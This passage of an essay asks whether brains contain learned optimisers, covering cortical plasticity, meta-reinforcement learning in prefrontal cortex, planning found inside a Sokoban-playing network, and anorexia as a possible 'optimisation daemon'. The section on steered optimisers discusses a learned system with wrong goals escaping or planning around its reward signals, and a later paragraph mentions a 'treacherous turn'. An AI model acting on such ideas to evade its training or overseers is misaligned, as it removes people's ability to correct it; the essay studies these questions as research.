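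This evidence is weak. A monkey that nurses for a long time doesn't necessarily have an adaptable visual cortex. In the study's data, Bornean orangutans nurse for longer than humans (about 1,637 days versus 1,095) but spend less of their sleep in REM (12% versus 21%). Closely related species also tend to resemble each other, so 25 species don't provide 25 independent tests. And many things besides REM sleep and adaptability decline with age.

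Adult visual cortex may also not be in much danger of takeover. In *Early Blindness Results in Developmental Plasticity for Auditory Motion Processing*, Jiang, Stecker and colleagues (2016) found that an area that normally responds to visual motion responded more strongly to moving sounds in people who became blind early. Losing sight later in life had no discernible effect. The study covers only one ability, and the blindfold experiment did find temporary changes in adults. But touch activated the blindfolded volunteers' visual cortex even though they presumably dreamed every night. A defender of the idea that dreaming protects visual cortex could answer that the volunteers also had no visual input during the day.

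Other theories explain REM sleep without brain areas competing for territory. *The Ponto-Geniculo-Occipital (PGO) Waves in Dreaming* describes the activation–synthesis hypothesis, in which the brainstem activates the brain more or less at random and the brain assembles dreams from the results. *The Sentinel Sleep Theory* holds that REM sleep makes animals less vulnerable than they would be if all their sleep were non-REM. *The Persistent Paradox of Rapid Eye Movement Sleep (REMS)* rejects the idea that REM sleep and dreaming are the same thing.

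Even if the defensive theory is right, visual cortex doesn't have to want its territory. Eagleman and Vaughn suggest that the waves start when visual connections weaken past a threshold. A thermostat similarly switches on a boiler when the temperature falls below a set point. Natural selection could have favoured a brain circuit like this because animals that kept their sight survived better.

### Does the cortex change its job?

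Makin and Krakauer argue that almost everyone has misdescribed these changes. They count a change as "reorganisation" only if an area receives a new input, performs a new computation on it, and so contributes to behaviour in a new way. Strengthening an existing input doesn't qualify. They conclude that reorganisation in this sense doesn't exist.

In the closest result to a takeover, researchers rerouted fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the auditory part of the thalamus. The animals' auditory cortex developed cells tuned to the angles of lines, arranged much as they are in the primary visual cortex. The ferrets could use this pathway to detect light, and lost the ability when the researchers destroyed the rewired cortex. But an animal can detect light without distinguishing angles, so the experiment didn't show that the new tuning was useful. Visual and auditory cortex may simply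 perform similar operations on whatever input they receive.

In blind people, the visual cortex responds to touch and sound mostly in its later areas, many of which also respond to touch and sound in sighted people. These areas often keep their specialities. For example, one area responds in sighted people to the sight of bodies and in blind people to body shapes they explore by hand, so it seems to do the same job with information from a different sense.

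Experiments on deaf cats support this. When researchers used cooling to temporarily switch off a part of the cortex that normally helps to locate sounds, deaf cats became much worse at locating things by sight, while hearing cats were unaffected. Cooling the primary auditory cortex had no effect on the deaf cats' vision. So the area that helped deaf cats locate things by sight was one that already dealt with location.

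Makin and Krakauer also point to children who were born with dense cataracts and had them surgically removed, some as late as age 12. The children could see something immediately, and even experienced a visual illusion of size. If other senses had taken over their visual cortex, it should have needed much longer to start processing images.

The objections to Cohen's Braille result are less conclusive. Stimulating visual cortex disrupted reading more than stimulating the touch area for the reading hand, which is odd if visual cortex had taken over only some of the touch processing. A later experiment found that stimulation also made it harder for blind people to process word meanings, so the Braille errors may have been partly language errors. Magnetic stimulation can also spread to connected areas. The case of the woman with strokes makes it harder to attribute the whole result to this spread,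 although a single patient can't show which part of her visual cortex she had needed for reading.

If visual cortex helps with language, that is another difficulty for Makin and Krakauer, because understanding a sentence isn't much like seeing. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, accept Makin and Krakauer's strict definition as reasonable but doubt that stronger existing inputs can explain all the findings. In people blind from birth, visual cortex responds more to grammatically complex sentences than to simple ones, and people with larger responses do better on grammar tests. Their visual cortex is also sensitive to the difficulty of mathematical problems. Yet even in people born without eyes, the connections between early visual areas still follow the layout of the visual field.

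Research on animals blinded very early also suggests that a brain area's inputs can change a great deal. *Short-Term Visual Deprivation, Tactile Acuity, and Haptic Solid Shape Discrimination* describes an experiment in which Kahn and Krubitzer removed both eyes from opossums four days after birth. In adulthood, neurons in what would have been primary visual cortex responded to touch, sound or both. This change is more thorough than any in the blindfold experiment, but it doesn't show what the neurons computed or whether the opossums used the result.

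Makin and Krakauer are probably right about most of the changes in adults. Their claim that no cortical area ever gains a new function is less convincing when applied to people blind from birth, mainly because of the results on language.

### The hand after amputation

The strongest claims about takeover in adults originally came from studies of touch. The somatosensory cortex contains a map of the body in which the face lies next to the hand. After amputating a monkey's finger, Michael Merzenich and colleagues found that the areas for neighbouring fingers expanded, but only by a millimetre or two. *Implications of CI therapy for visual deficit training* describes a later study by Tim Pons and colleagues of monkeys that had lost all sensation from an arm. The whole arm area responded to the face, and the face area had "invaded" 10 to 14 millimetres of cortex.

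In *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025) scanned three adults twice before a planned arm amputation and several times afterwards, for as long as five years in one case. After the amputation, all three could still feel their missing hand and try to move its fingers. In the scanner they tapped each finger, or tried to if it was missing, and pursed their lips.

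Attempts to move the missing fingers activated much the same parts of the map as moving the real fingers had. The researchers used brain activity from before the amputation to train a computer program to recognise each finger. It could still do this well above chance afterwards, with an accuracy of about 90% for one participant after 18 months and 67% for another after five years. The lip area didn't expand into the hand area. It didn't seem to expand over longer periods either, since 26 people who had lost a limb an average of 23.5 years earlier had similar maps. Kikkert, Kolasinski and colleagues (2016), in *Revealing the neural fingerprints of a missing hand*, had already found maps of individual fingers decades after amputation.

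The earlier monkey studies may have found such a large invasion because of how they mapped the cortex. A monkey can't report that it still feels a missing hand, so researchers touched the remaining parts of its body and assigned each patch of cortex to the part that produced the largest response. With no hand to touch, they could assign the hand area to the face even if it responded only weakly to the face.

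The study had only three participants, all with vivid phantom hands. Two showed signs that brain activity for the missing hand's fingers had become slightly less distinct than for the other hand's. The hand map may also depend on commands to move the missing fingers, and some researchers think it could survive while the same cells gain weaker inputs from elsewhere. But the study is evidence against the idea that neighbouring areas take over any adult cortex that loses its input.

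### Do neurons compete for their own benefit?

In 1972 Harry Klopf, a scientist working for the US Air Force, proposed that neurons are hedonists, with excitation as their pleasure and inhibition as their pain. In his theory, when a neuron fires, the connections that contributed briefly become eligible for change. The excitatory ones strengthen if more excitation follows, and the inhibitory ones strengthen if inhibition follows. The neuron gradually comes to fire in situations where firing brings more excitation. Klopf's ideas influenced Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who developed much of modern reinforcement learning.

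In 2003 the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung applied a similar idea to synapses. A synapse releases its chemical transmitter only some of the times a signal reaches it. In Seung's model, a synapse becomes more likely to release transmitter if reward follows a release, and less likely if reward follows a failure to release. Seung called these synapses "hedonistic". He showed that when each one follows this rule separately, together they tend to increase the reward of the whole network, which serves the animal.

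In *Competition in the brain*, Dennett (2008) took the idea of selfish neurons more literally. The parts of a computer receive power whatever they do, but he thought that neurons had to compete for energy and raw materials, and that they used rewards such as dopamine to "buy" more influence in their networks. He added that they still cooperate, unlike cancer cells. In a later interview he suggested that neurons might have become slightly feral, recovering abilities of their single-celled ancestors. *Has Dennett Undercut His Own Position* (2015) reports that he admitted this was highly speculative.

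Dennett's main evidence was how readily cortex finds new uses. In *Dennett on the selfish neuron, etc*, he argues that neurons without work stop receiving the chemicals they need and eventually die, so they are eager to help with something else. He says the blindfold experiment lasted eight weeks, but Merabet's volunteers wore blindfolds for only five days. Idle neurons would hardly be close to dying after an hour or even five days, and the unmasking of existing connections explains the speed of the change better.

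Some neurons do compete for survival during development, when many die because they don't get enough of certain proteins from the cells they connect to. But this selection doesn't require neurons to pursue anything. *Multiple drafts* also objects that neurons depend too much on the glial cells around them to act independently.

A comment on the selfish neuron post draws a comparison with red-black trees, which programmers use to keep data in order. When one branch grows much longer than another, the tree is rebalanced by rules that apply only to small groups of neighbouring items, though it can look as if the tree has the goal of staying balanced. The rule for the kitten's eyes works in much the same way. It explains why closing one eye has a larger effect than closing both, without assuming that the cell, the synapses or the eyes have a goal.

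Unlike Hebb's rule, Klopf's description predicts that what happens to a neuron after it fires should change how it fires later. Larry Stein and colleagues tested this in the early 1990s with slices of rat hippocampus, a structure important for memory. When they applied dopamine to a cell immediately after it fired in a burst, the cell produced more bursts. Dopamine that arrived regardless of what the cell was doing didn't have this effect. This gives Klopf some support, but the cell's behaviour was more like a habit than a choice based on outcomes. The cell repeated what had been reinforced, and nothing suggests that it compared one pattern of firing with another. Dennett himself, in an interview with Tufts Now (2020), described each neuron as "individually myopic and more clueless than termites or ants".

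Kevin Simler extends the idea from neurons to whole parts of the brain in his essay *Neurons Gone Wild*. He argues that a module such as an edge detector inherits the selfishness of its neurons, which wither without work, and so "wants" to keep its job. But a neuron's interests can differ from its module's. A neuron that only needs to stay active could join any network that will use it, so selfish neurons should leave a failing module instead of defending it. For example, when a blind person's visual cortex starts to respond to Braille, its neurons stay active even though they no longer process sight.

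Like Dennett with the intentional stance, Simler judges talk of agents by how much it explains. For ocular dominance, it explains less than the local rules do. In Rittenhouse's kittens, an eye with its lid closed, which still sent weak signals, lost more cells than a silenced eye. If eyes were fighting to keep their cells, weak signals should have helped more than none.

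## Has learning produced optimisers elsewhere in the brain?

The prefrontal cortex is a better candidate for an optimiser than visual cortex because people rely on it to plan, to keep a rule in mind and to change what they do when an action stops working. One theory of how the prefrontal cortex learns has persuaded some AI safety researchers that the brain contains a mesa-optimiser.

### A learning algorithm made of activity

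On the standard account of reward learning, dopamine carries the reward prediction error, and synapses in the striatum change slightly after each error. Prefrontal neurons keep track of what an animal recently chose, what it earned and what each option is now worth. They seem to do much the same job in a different way, and it isn't obvious why a brain would need both systems.

In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang and Kurth-Nelson (2018) proposed that one system for learning from reward produces another. In the first, dopamine slowly adjusts the connections within a network made up of the prefrontal cortex and the parts of the striatum and thalamus linked to it. After enough experience, the network's activity becomes a second system, which learns within a few trials because activity changes much faster than connections do. Wang and Kurth-Nelson expect this to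 happen whenever a network has a memory, reward trains its connections, and the network faces a series of related tasks.

They demonstrated the effect in an artificial recurrent network playing a "two-armed bandit", a game named after slot machines. On each trial the network chose left or right, and each side gave a reward with its own probability, which changed from one episode to the next. After many episodes, the researchers froze the network's weights (the strengths of its connections) and gave it new problems. It still tried both sides and gradually settled on the better one, about as efficiently as standard algorithms for the task.

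A single memory unit shows how a network can learn with frozen weights. Suppose the two probabilities always add up to 1, as they did in one version of the game, so a failure on the left is evidence for the right. After each trial the unit updates its activity:

new memory = 0.8 × old memory + evidence

The evidence is +1 if the outcome favours the left (a reward there, or no reward on the right) and −1 if it favours the right. The chance of choosing the right side next is 1/(1 + eᵐ), where m is the memory, so both sides are equally likely when m is 0.

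| Trial | Choice | Reward | Evidence | Memory afterwards | Chance of choosing right next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | no | −1 | −1.00 | 73% |
| 2 | right | yes | −1 | −1.80 | 86% |
| 3 | right | yes | −1 | −2.44 | 92% |
| 4 | right | no | +1 | −0.95 | 72% |
| 5 | right | yes | −1 | −1.76 | 85% |

The 0.8 is a weight and stays fixed throughout, while the memory is just activity and changes. If the sides now swapped, two failures in a row on the right would raise the memory to 0.67, and the unit would start to favour the left. The slow, dopamine-like learning finds a good value for the weight before the game starts. In a game where the sides swapped often, a value below 0.8 would work better because old evidence would fade sooner.

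### Matching the animals

Wang and Kurth-Nelson compared networks of this kind with earlier experiments. In one, monkeys chose between two targets whose chances of yielding juice kept changing. Neurons in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex carried information about the last choice, the last reward and the current value of the options. Units in the trained network carried the same information, although nobody had designed them to.

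In a second experiment, only one of two targets gave monkeys juice, and the targets occasionally swapped roles without warning. Once a monkey discovered that one target had changed, its dopamine neurons also responded differently to the other, before the monkey had experienced any new outcome there. A system that learned each target's value separately couldn't do this. The network reproduced the effect because its activity represented which target was currently rewarded, and its reward predictions depended on that activity.

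People learn faster from each outcome when payoffs are changing quickly. The network did too, and its trial-by-trial learning rate was orders of magnitude higher than the 0.00005 used to adjust its weights during training. The learning algorithm inside the network was therefore quite different from the one that had trained the network.

The simulation closest to everyday learning copied a classic study by Harry Harlow. He gave monkeys pairs of unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food, and replaced both objects after six trials. The monkeys learned each pair slowly at first, but with enough practice they needed only one trial to learn which object hid the food. Some of the networks learned to do this from images, but only 14 of the 50 that Wang and Kurth-Nelson trained reached top performance, so meeting their three conditions evidently doesn't guarantee a good learning algorithm.

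These simulations show only that the theory could explain the animals' behaviour, because Wang and Kurth-Nelson looked for broad similarities and treated the whole prefrontal cortex as one uniform network. A better test would be to freeze the connections in a real brain.

### Blocking plasticity in mice

Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023) came close to doing this in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*. They studied the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex just above the eyes, in mice that chose between two water spouts. For instance, one spout might have a 60% chance of containing water on each trial, and the other a 10% chance. The probabilities changed without warning every 60 to 80 trials. Over weeks of training, the mice got better at using recent rewards to choose a spout.

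The researchers gave some mice a protein that, under blue light, blocks an enzyme synapses need to strengthen but leaves existing connections intact. When they switched on the light after every choice for 30 sessions, these mice were slower than control mice to learn to use recent rewards. But the same treatment had no detectable effect on the choices of other mice that were already experts, and the experts kept adapting whenever the better spout changed.

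In expert mice, silencing the orbitofrontal cortex altogether before a choice largely removed the influence of past rewards on that choice. The mice fell back on their habitual preference for left or right, but mostly recovered on the following trials. Slow learning therefore depended on changes to connections in the orbitofrontal cortex, while fast learning depended on activity there, as the theory predicts.

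However, the treatment blocked only one kind of plasticity in one area. Synapses in the striatum could still have changed from trial to trial and produced some of the fast learning. The mice also differed from the artificial networks that Hattori and colleagues trained on the same task. Water stayed at a spout until a mouse collected it, so the longer a mouse ignored a spout, the more likely it was to find water there. The networks learned to exploit this, but the mice didn't. Even so, the experiment is much stronger evidence than the simulations are that one part of the brain can contain two learning processes, one of which shapes the other.

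### Does learning imply search?

In August 2020 Adam Scholl summarised the theory in a post on the forum LessWrong, based partly on an interview with Matthew Botvinick, one of its authors. Scholl considered it an example of mesa-optimisation, since one learning algorithm had produced another without anyone intending it. He also wondered whether anorexia might be a case of this going wrong, and why worse failures were so rare.

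Rohin Shah, who had doubted that search was the right thing to look for, replied that the result gave almost no evidence about search. Any good policy for a bandit task has to depend on past rewards. Suppose one side gives a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, with the better side chosen at random for each episode. A network that ignores its past rewards will earn 0.5 per trial on average, while one that always chose the better side would earn 0.75. So if training works at all, it will produce a network whose choices depend on past rewards.

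*Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this kind of training in similar terms. The slow process looks for the rule for choosing the next action from past events that earns the most reward. If it succeeds completely, the network behaves like an ideal statistician who knew in advance what sort of problems to expect. This description of the network's behaviour leaves open whether the network produces it by searching.

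Evan Hubinger, first author of "Risks from Learned Optimization", agreed with Shah that the result was not new evidence of mesa-optimisation. The basic effect was already known, as *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), which first reported the bandit simulation, cites a 2002 overview of recurrent networks that adapt with fixed weights.

The single memory unit supports Shah's objection. It learns which side is rewarded just by keeping a running total that fades. It never predicts what would follow from choosing either side.

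Scholl answered that there were also signs of planning, probably referring to the simulation of the "two-step task", which psychologists use to separate planning from habit. For example, an animal might choose between two buttons that lead to two rooms. Button A leads to room 1 on 80% of trials and to room 2 on the rest, while button B does the reverse. One room gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and occasionally these odds swap. Suppose the animal presses A, ends up in room 2 by chance, and finds a reward there. If it acts from habit, it will press A again, because pressing A came before the reward. If it plans, it will press B, because B is more likely to lead to room 2.

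Rats and people tend to choose as a planner would. The network did too with its weights frozen, even though the rule that trained it simply reinforced actions that preceded reward.

But the single memory unit can also pass this test. Suppose the evidence is +1 when room 1 gives a reward or room 2 doesn't, and −1 in the opposite cases, and that a positive memory favours button A. A reward in room 2 then makes the unit more likely to press B. The unit doesn't compute where B leads, because training has already built that into its connections. Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan warned in 2015 that animals could produce the planner's pattern in a similar way, by inferring which room is currently good and using a separate habit for each case. One way to tell the difference would be to switch the buttons' destinations and let the animal discover this without any rewards. A planner should change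 buttons immediately, while the memory unit would keep pressing the old one.

Shah and Hubinger therefore seem right that these simulations don't establish search, but the simulations do matter for Kenton's test of changed consequences. When visual cortex adapted, it was usually because a slower process changed its connections. The prefrontal network adapts through its own activity, as if the table of chess replies could retrain itself during a game. That makes the network a better candidate for having a goal than anything in the visual system, though only for the kinds of problem it was trained on.

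The fast algorithm's goal might differ slightly from what training rewarded. Wang and Kurth-Nelson also simulated an experiment in which researchers artificially triggered dopamine release after a lever failed to deliver food, and animals came to prefer that lever. A network that received prediction errors as an input developed the same preference with its weights frozen. The fast algorithm followed the signal that normally accompanies food, much as the maze-runner followed the colour red.

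### What a plan looks like from inside

Researchers can't tell from behaviour alone whether a network plans, but they can look for a plan inside it. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for one in an artificial network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. The player can't pull a box back, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The network had learned from reward alone, without a built-in planning procedure or model of the game's rules.

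The researchers first trained simple classifiers to predict from the network's activity whether the network would later push a box off each square, and in which direction. These predictions were far more accurate than predictions from the board alone. When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions from the network's activity usually formed routes from boxes to targets before the network had made the moves.

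Next, the researchers watched these routes develop. Several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Sometimes the network began planning a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When the researchers made it wait for five moves before playing, its plans became more accurate as it waited.

Finally, the researchers changed the network's plans. They built puzzles with a short route and a long one, then altered the network's activity to mark the short route as one it would never use and to add an arrow pointing towards the long one. If the arrows were only a by-product, they should not have affected the route the network took. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the network solved the puzzle by the long route, with the range across its three layers. For comparison, the researchers also made random changes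 of similar size.

| What the edited plan controlled | Edited plan | Random change |
|---|---|---|
| Where the player walked | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| Where the player pushed a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

This is close to what the strict definition of an optimiser requires, because the network represents possible routes, revises them before acting and then follows them. The evidence that it scores routes is weakest, since it comes mostly from examples in which the network dropped a bad route, and Bush and colleagues didn't identify a quantity inside the network that ranks routes. Sokoban is also unusually easy to study because the network's layers have the same grid layout as the board.

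The rewriting step is important because a network can contain information about its future without using it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes between language-model activity that reveals a plan to a classifier and activity that changes the model's output when researchers alter it, and finds that the presence of one doesn't guarantee the other.

Neuroscientists have some evidence from reading brain activity. In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded from the hippocampus of rats that had paused at a fork in a maze. While the rats stood still, cells that normally fire at particular places fired in sequence, as if the rats were running down one arm and then the other. This looks like a comparison of possible routes. To match the Sokoban result, researchers would also have to change such a sequence and show that this makes the rat take a different arm.

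### Steered optimisers

If the brain does contain a system that plans, it needn't have come from the process that "Risks from Learned Optimization" describes, a search over inner algorithms. Byrnes thinks the cortex is instead what he calls a "steered optimiser".

A steered optimiser starts with an algorithm for learning, planning and acting, which in a brain came from natural selection. The algorithm runs once, for a lifetime, while a second system monitors it and sends it rewards. It learns what predicts those rewards, adopts some of these things as goals and plans how to get them. In Byrnes's example, someone tries a new food and finds it delicious. She now has a goal she didn't have a minute earlier, and she may start shopping at a different supermarket to achieve it.

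| | Search over algorithms | Steered optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Where the inner algorithm comes from | the outer process finds it | it is there from the start |
| What the outer process does | changes the algorithm after scoring it | sends rewards while the algorithm runs |
| Where goals come from | whatever did well in training | rewards received so far |
| How many lives it takes | perhaps millions | as few as one |

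The human brain fits both columns, because natural selection searched over brains while the hypothalamus and brainstem steer each individual one. In Wang and Kurth-Nelson's theory, dopamine shapes the inner algorithm as well as its goals, which blurs the distinction further. An experiment might distinguish their theory from Byrnes's. Wang and Kurth-Nelson predict that disrupting dopamine signals early in training should prevent planner-like behaviour from developing properly. On Byrnes's account, the ability to plan is built in, so it should presumably survive the disruption, although the animal might lack the motivation to use it.

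A steered inner system can still resist its steering, as people do when they anticipate the signals and interfere with them. Byrnes says that practically every productivity hack does this. Someone who promises to pay a friend £20 every time she misses the gym is arranging to get a worse signal for staying at home. People also protect some goals more than others. Byrnes says he wouldn't mind if he stopped enjoying chocolate, but if making the world better ever stopped feeling fulfilling, he would want to alter his brain to restore that feeling. One commenter suggested that a steered optimiser with the wrong goals would want to escape its steering as soon as possible, and so might make a clumsy attempt before it was capable enough to succeed. Byrnes replied that the optimiser might take so long to understand the signals that by then it could plan around them skilfully.

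To do any of this, a system has to represent its own goals and predict what would change them. On Byrnes's account, this takes most of the cortex working with other structures. Visual cortex supplies part of the optimiser's world model but is not an optimiser itself.

### How vision compares

Wang and Kurth-Nelson suggest that the effect they describe might occur only in the loop that runs through the prefrontal cortex, although they can't rule out other loops. For the effect to occur, a loop must receive information about recent actions and rewards and hold it long enough to use it. According to "Risks from Learned Optimization", training is more likely to produce an optimiser when the environment is varied and the task benefits from planning.

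| Condition | Prefrontal cortex | Visual cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | holds choices and rewards from one trial to the next | mostly brief, though V1 can stay active until an expected reward |
| Training by reward | central to the theory | most changes occur without it |
| Information about actions and rewards | plentiful | present, but with unclear uses |
| Varied tasks | rules and payoffs keep changing | scenes vary a lot, the job of interpreting them much less |
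| Need for planning | high when actions have delayed effects | low for recognition |

Planning is probably the most important of these conditions for the strict definition. Variety favours compact rules over stored answers, but a compact rule need not involve search. In the bandit game, each trial has four possible results (left or right, rewarded or not), so there are more than a million possible histories after ten trials, too many for a network to sensibly store an answer for each. A single fading total can replace all those answers. In Sokoban, a push that looks harmless can ruin the puzzle 20 moves later, so simple totals are much less useful, and researchers found something like search there.

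Recognition is more like the bandit game in this respect. There are far more possible images than anyone could store, but a fixed series of filters handles most of them, and the harder ones take only slightly longer. Seeing an object as a chair doesn't use up a move or prevent a better interpretation. Looking at one thing does mean missing another, but the next eye movement can usually correct a bad one.

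The later visual areas are harder to rule out as optimisers than V1. In 1996 Frank Middleton and Peter Strick found that in monkeys the basal ganglia, which include the striatum, send signals through the thalamus to part of the inferior temporal cortex. This area therefore belongs to a loop broadly like the prefrontal one. In mice, the higher visual areas towards the front also developed a signal that anticipated reward.

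Hattori's method could test whether such an area has a fast learning algorithm of its own. Researchers would train mice until they were experts at a task in which the rewarded visual feature kept changing, for example from colour to direction of motion. They would then block plasticity in the higher visual area and, in a separate test, silence it. If the mice still adapted to each change with plasticity blocked, but stopped adapting when the area was silenced, the evidence for a learning algorithm there would be about as strong as it is for the orbitofrontal cortex. To show that the area searched, researchers would still have to find the candidates it was comparing.

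## Can anorexia, addiction and obsessive-compulsive disorder be explained as optimisation daemons?

If learning can produce a planner inside the brain, it might sometimes produce one with the wrong goal. Adam Scholl asked whether this could explain anorexia nervosa, in which people eat so little that they can starve. He thought that addiction and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) might be similar. People with OCD have distressing thoughts that they can't dismiss, and feel driven to repeat actions such as washing or checking. In all three disorders, people keep doing things that harm them, often while wishing they could stop. One possible explanation is an optimisation daemon, a learned optimiser whose goal conflicts with the objective that shaped it. But an itch also makes people do things they wish they could stop, so the idea needs to make predictions that could turn out to be false.

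### What a daemon should look like

If a daemon causes a disorder, the disorder should have four features:

- **A stable goal.** The goal should stay the same for months or years, even when the behaviour changes.
- **Flexible means.** When one route to the goal closes, the person should find another, including routes that have never paid off before.
- **Resistance to correction.** Rewards, punishments and treatment should have trouble removing the goal.
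- **An origin in learning.** If natural selection had built the drive in directly, it would be an instinct.

Ordinary ambitions have all four features too. A violinist who practises six hours a day has a stable goal, finds another room when the neighbours complain, ignores advice to change career, and wasn't born wanting to play the violin. Passing these tests therefore doesn't show that one part of a brain has taken control from the rest, although failing them does count against the daemon explanation.

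### An optimiser for thinness

Scholl explained his idea in the discussion of his post about prefrontal learning, *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*. He wasn't confident in it, but he found it natural to think that an optimiser for thinness sometimes arises in a brain and becomes powerful enough to make the person pursue thinness at the expense of nearly everything else. He singled out anorexia because he was looking for failures that kill people, and he thought addiction and OCD rarely did. His claim about addiction is doubtful, since drug overdoses killed more than 100,000 people in the United States in 2022.

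Another commenter, Douglas Knight, objected that people with anorexia very rarely starve to death. Many die by suicide, which is also common in schizophrenia and which he thought had no obvious connection with a goal of being thin. Scholl replied that he had meant deaths from the damage caused by eating too little.

Recent figures partly support both of them. Lai, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Review and Meta‐Analysis of Mortality in Patients With Anorexia Nervosa*, combined 22 studies and found about five times as many deaths among patients as among people of the same age and sex in the general population. Suicide accounted for 21% of deaths and heart problems for 19%. *All-cause and cause-specific mortality risk in individuals with eating disorders* (2026) reports a similar ratio of 5.5 for deaths from all causes, and almost 10 for suicide. *Mortality and hospital admissions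 in people with eating disorders*, which used English primary care records, found a lower ratio of about 3.5. Knight's impression of the suicide risk may come from older work, such as *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the risk of suicide in eating disorders* (2011), which put the suicide ratio at 31 but noted that the risk had fallen over recent decades.

Among the most severely ill patients, deaths from anorexia itself are more common than Knight suggested. *Causes of death in patients with a history of severe anorexia nervosa* (2024) reports 35 deaths among 370 patients. Anorexia was listed as a cause in 24 of these deaths, and only two were suicides.

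These numbers show that anorexia is dangerous, but they are weak evidence about whether it involves an optimiser. Seizures also kill people, without any planning. Dying doesn't serve a goal of being thin, so the death rate doesn't measure how well anything inside the brain is planning.

The four features are more informative. Many patients do keep the same goal for years. But in 1993 Sing Lee and colleagues reported that 41 of 70 patients with anorexia in Hong Kong had no fear of being fat and gave other reasons for not eating, such as feeling bloated or having no appetite. If people can develop much the same illness without wanting to be thin, an optimiser for thinness can't be the general explanation.

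The best evidence for Scholl's idea is that some patients with anorexia are flexible in how they restrict food. Clinicians often find that when a treatment programme blocks one method, these patients look for another. A simple habit wouldn't produce this behaviour, but fear would. According to *From Desire to Dread*, fear of gaining weight and the wish to avoid calories largely determine what people with anorexia choose to eat. Similarly, someone who is terrified of flying may become extremely good at planning train journeys because her one planner takes her fear into account, and we don't need a second optimiser in her brain to explain it.

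### How people with anorexia choose food

Researchers can use brain imaging to look for a second planner. Most of these studies use a task in which people rate foods for healthiness and taste, then choose between each food and one they rated as neutral. They later receive one of their choices as a snack, so they have a reason to answer honestly. Foerde, Steinglass and colleagues (2015), in *Neural Mechanisms Supporting Maladaptive Food Choices in Anorexia Nervosa*, found that the dorsal striatum, the upper part of the striatum, was more involved in these choices in people with anorexia than in healthy people. Among the patients, activity in circuits connecting the dorsal striatum with the frontal lobes correlated with how much they ate the next day.

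Many researchers took this as a sign of habit, because the dorsal striatum helps to store habits. *Neurobiological model of the persistence of anorexia nervosa* (Steinglass and Walsh, 2016) uses habit to explain why anorexia lasts so long. *Habits and Persistent Food Restriction in Patients with Anorexia Nervosa*, a review of the research, describes the usual theory that people first restrict food to achieve something, such as losing weight, and that the restriction becomes automatic with enough repetition. Daphna Shohamy, who co-wrote the 2015 study, suggested in Columbia University's announcement that its findings might link anorexia with drug abuse and gambling.

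The habit interpretation has two problems. The later studies by the same group focused on the caudate, the inner part of the dorsal striatum. In rats, the corresponding region is needed for goal-directed control, while habits depend on a region further out. Activity in the caudate is therefore at least as compatible with planning as with habit. The task also includes many foods that patients may never have had to choose between before, and it is hard to explain a new choice as a habit.

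Whatever the mechanism, the food choices seen in anorexia can persist through treatment. Foerde, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in brain and behavior during food-based decision-making*, tested 24 women with anorexia when they entered hospital and again about two months later, when they had reached a normal weight. Their mood and other psychological symptoms had improved, but they chose high-fat foods no more often than before. Caudate activity no longer differed significantly between patients and healthy women, although the difference had been only barely significant at admission. Women whose caudate activity fell more tended to choose more high-fat foods.

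Patients with anorexia often manage to eat enough in hospital and then struggle when they go home. This looks a little like a treacherous turn, but a fear or a habit could also explain it. Strong incentives can temporarily override either one, and it would return when the incentives ended.

In *Different Brain Regions Support Deliberation during Food Choice*, Muratore, Hartnett and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how patients decide. Thirty patients and 29 healthy women rated how much they would like to eat each of 60 foods, then chose between pairs of them 210 times. They also judged whether there were more yellow or blue dots on a screen. The researchers modelled each decision as a running total of evidence, as in the experiment on wishful seeing.

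The patients chose very different foods from the healthy women but seemed to decide in the same way. They followed their own ratings just as consistently, and the model's estimates of how quickly they gathered evidence and how much they needed before choosing didn't clearly differ between the groups. Activity in a part of the prefrontal cortex that tracks value rose with the patients' ratings much as it did with other people's. The main difference was that the patients' striatum was more active when they took longer to choose a food. Muratore and colleagues concluded that the illness affects the values that go into the decision, not the decision process.

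Patients with anorexia made choices that matched their own ratings of the foods, which counts against the idea that a separate part overrides the rest of the brain. If an optimiser for thinness had to override the person's own preferences at each meal, we might expect patients to rate a food highly and then reject it. However, the ratings measured how much patients wanted to eat each food, so the illness could already have affected the ratings. The study was also smaller than planned, and its evidence that the two groups decide in the same way is fairly weak.

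Scholl had considered whether the illness changes the values themselves. Some people with anorexia come to find food repulsive even when they want to recover, and he wondered whether the prefrontal cortex might be altering the brain's reward signals. That would be a very strong form of resistance to correction, because the learned system would be changing the signals that train it. These experiments don't rule it out. But starvation, anxiety or inherited differences could also change how appealing food is, and Muratore and colleagues couldn't tell whether the unusual striatal activity was a cause or a result of the illness.

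Inherited differences clearly affect the risk of anorexia. In 2019 Hunna Watson, Cynthia Bulik and colleagues compared the DNA of almost 17,000 people with anorexia with that of more than 55,000 others and found eight regions of the genome associated with the illness. Some of the genetic variants also affect the risk of OCD, depression and anxiety, and others are connected with metabolism. People with a higher genetic risk of anorexia tend to have genes that lower the risk of type 2 diabetes and make the body more sensitive to insulin, and genes that affect body weight don't fully explain this. Watson and colleagues suggested thinking of anorexia as partly a metabolic disorder.

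A supporter of the daemon account could reply that genes influence what people learn. Someone who finds it unusually easy to go without food might be more likely to learn that fasting is rewarding. This is plausible, but it makes metabolism part of the explanation and leaves less for an inner optimiser to explain.

### Addiction as an error that learning can't cancel

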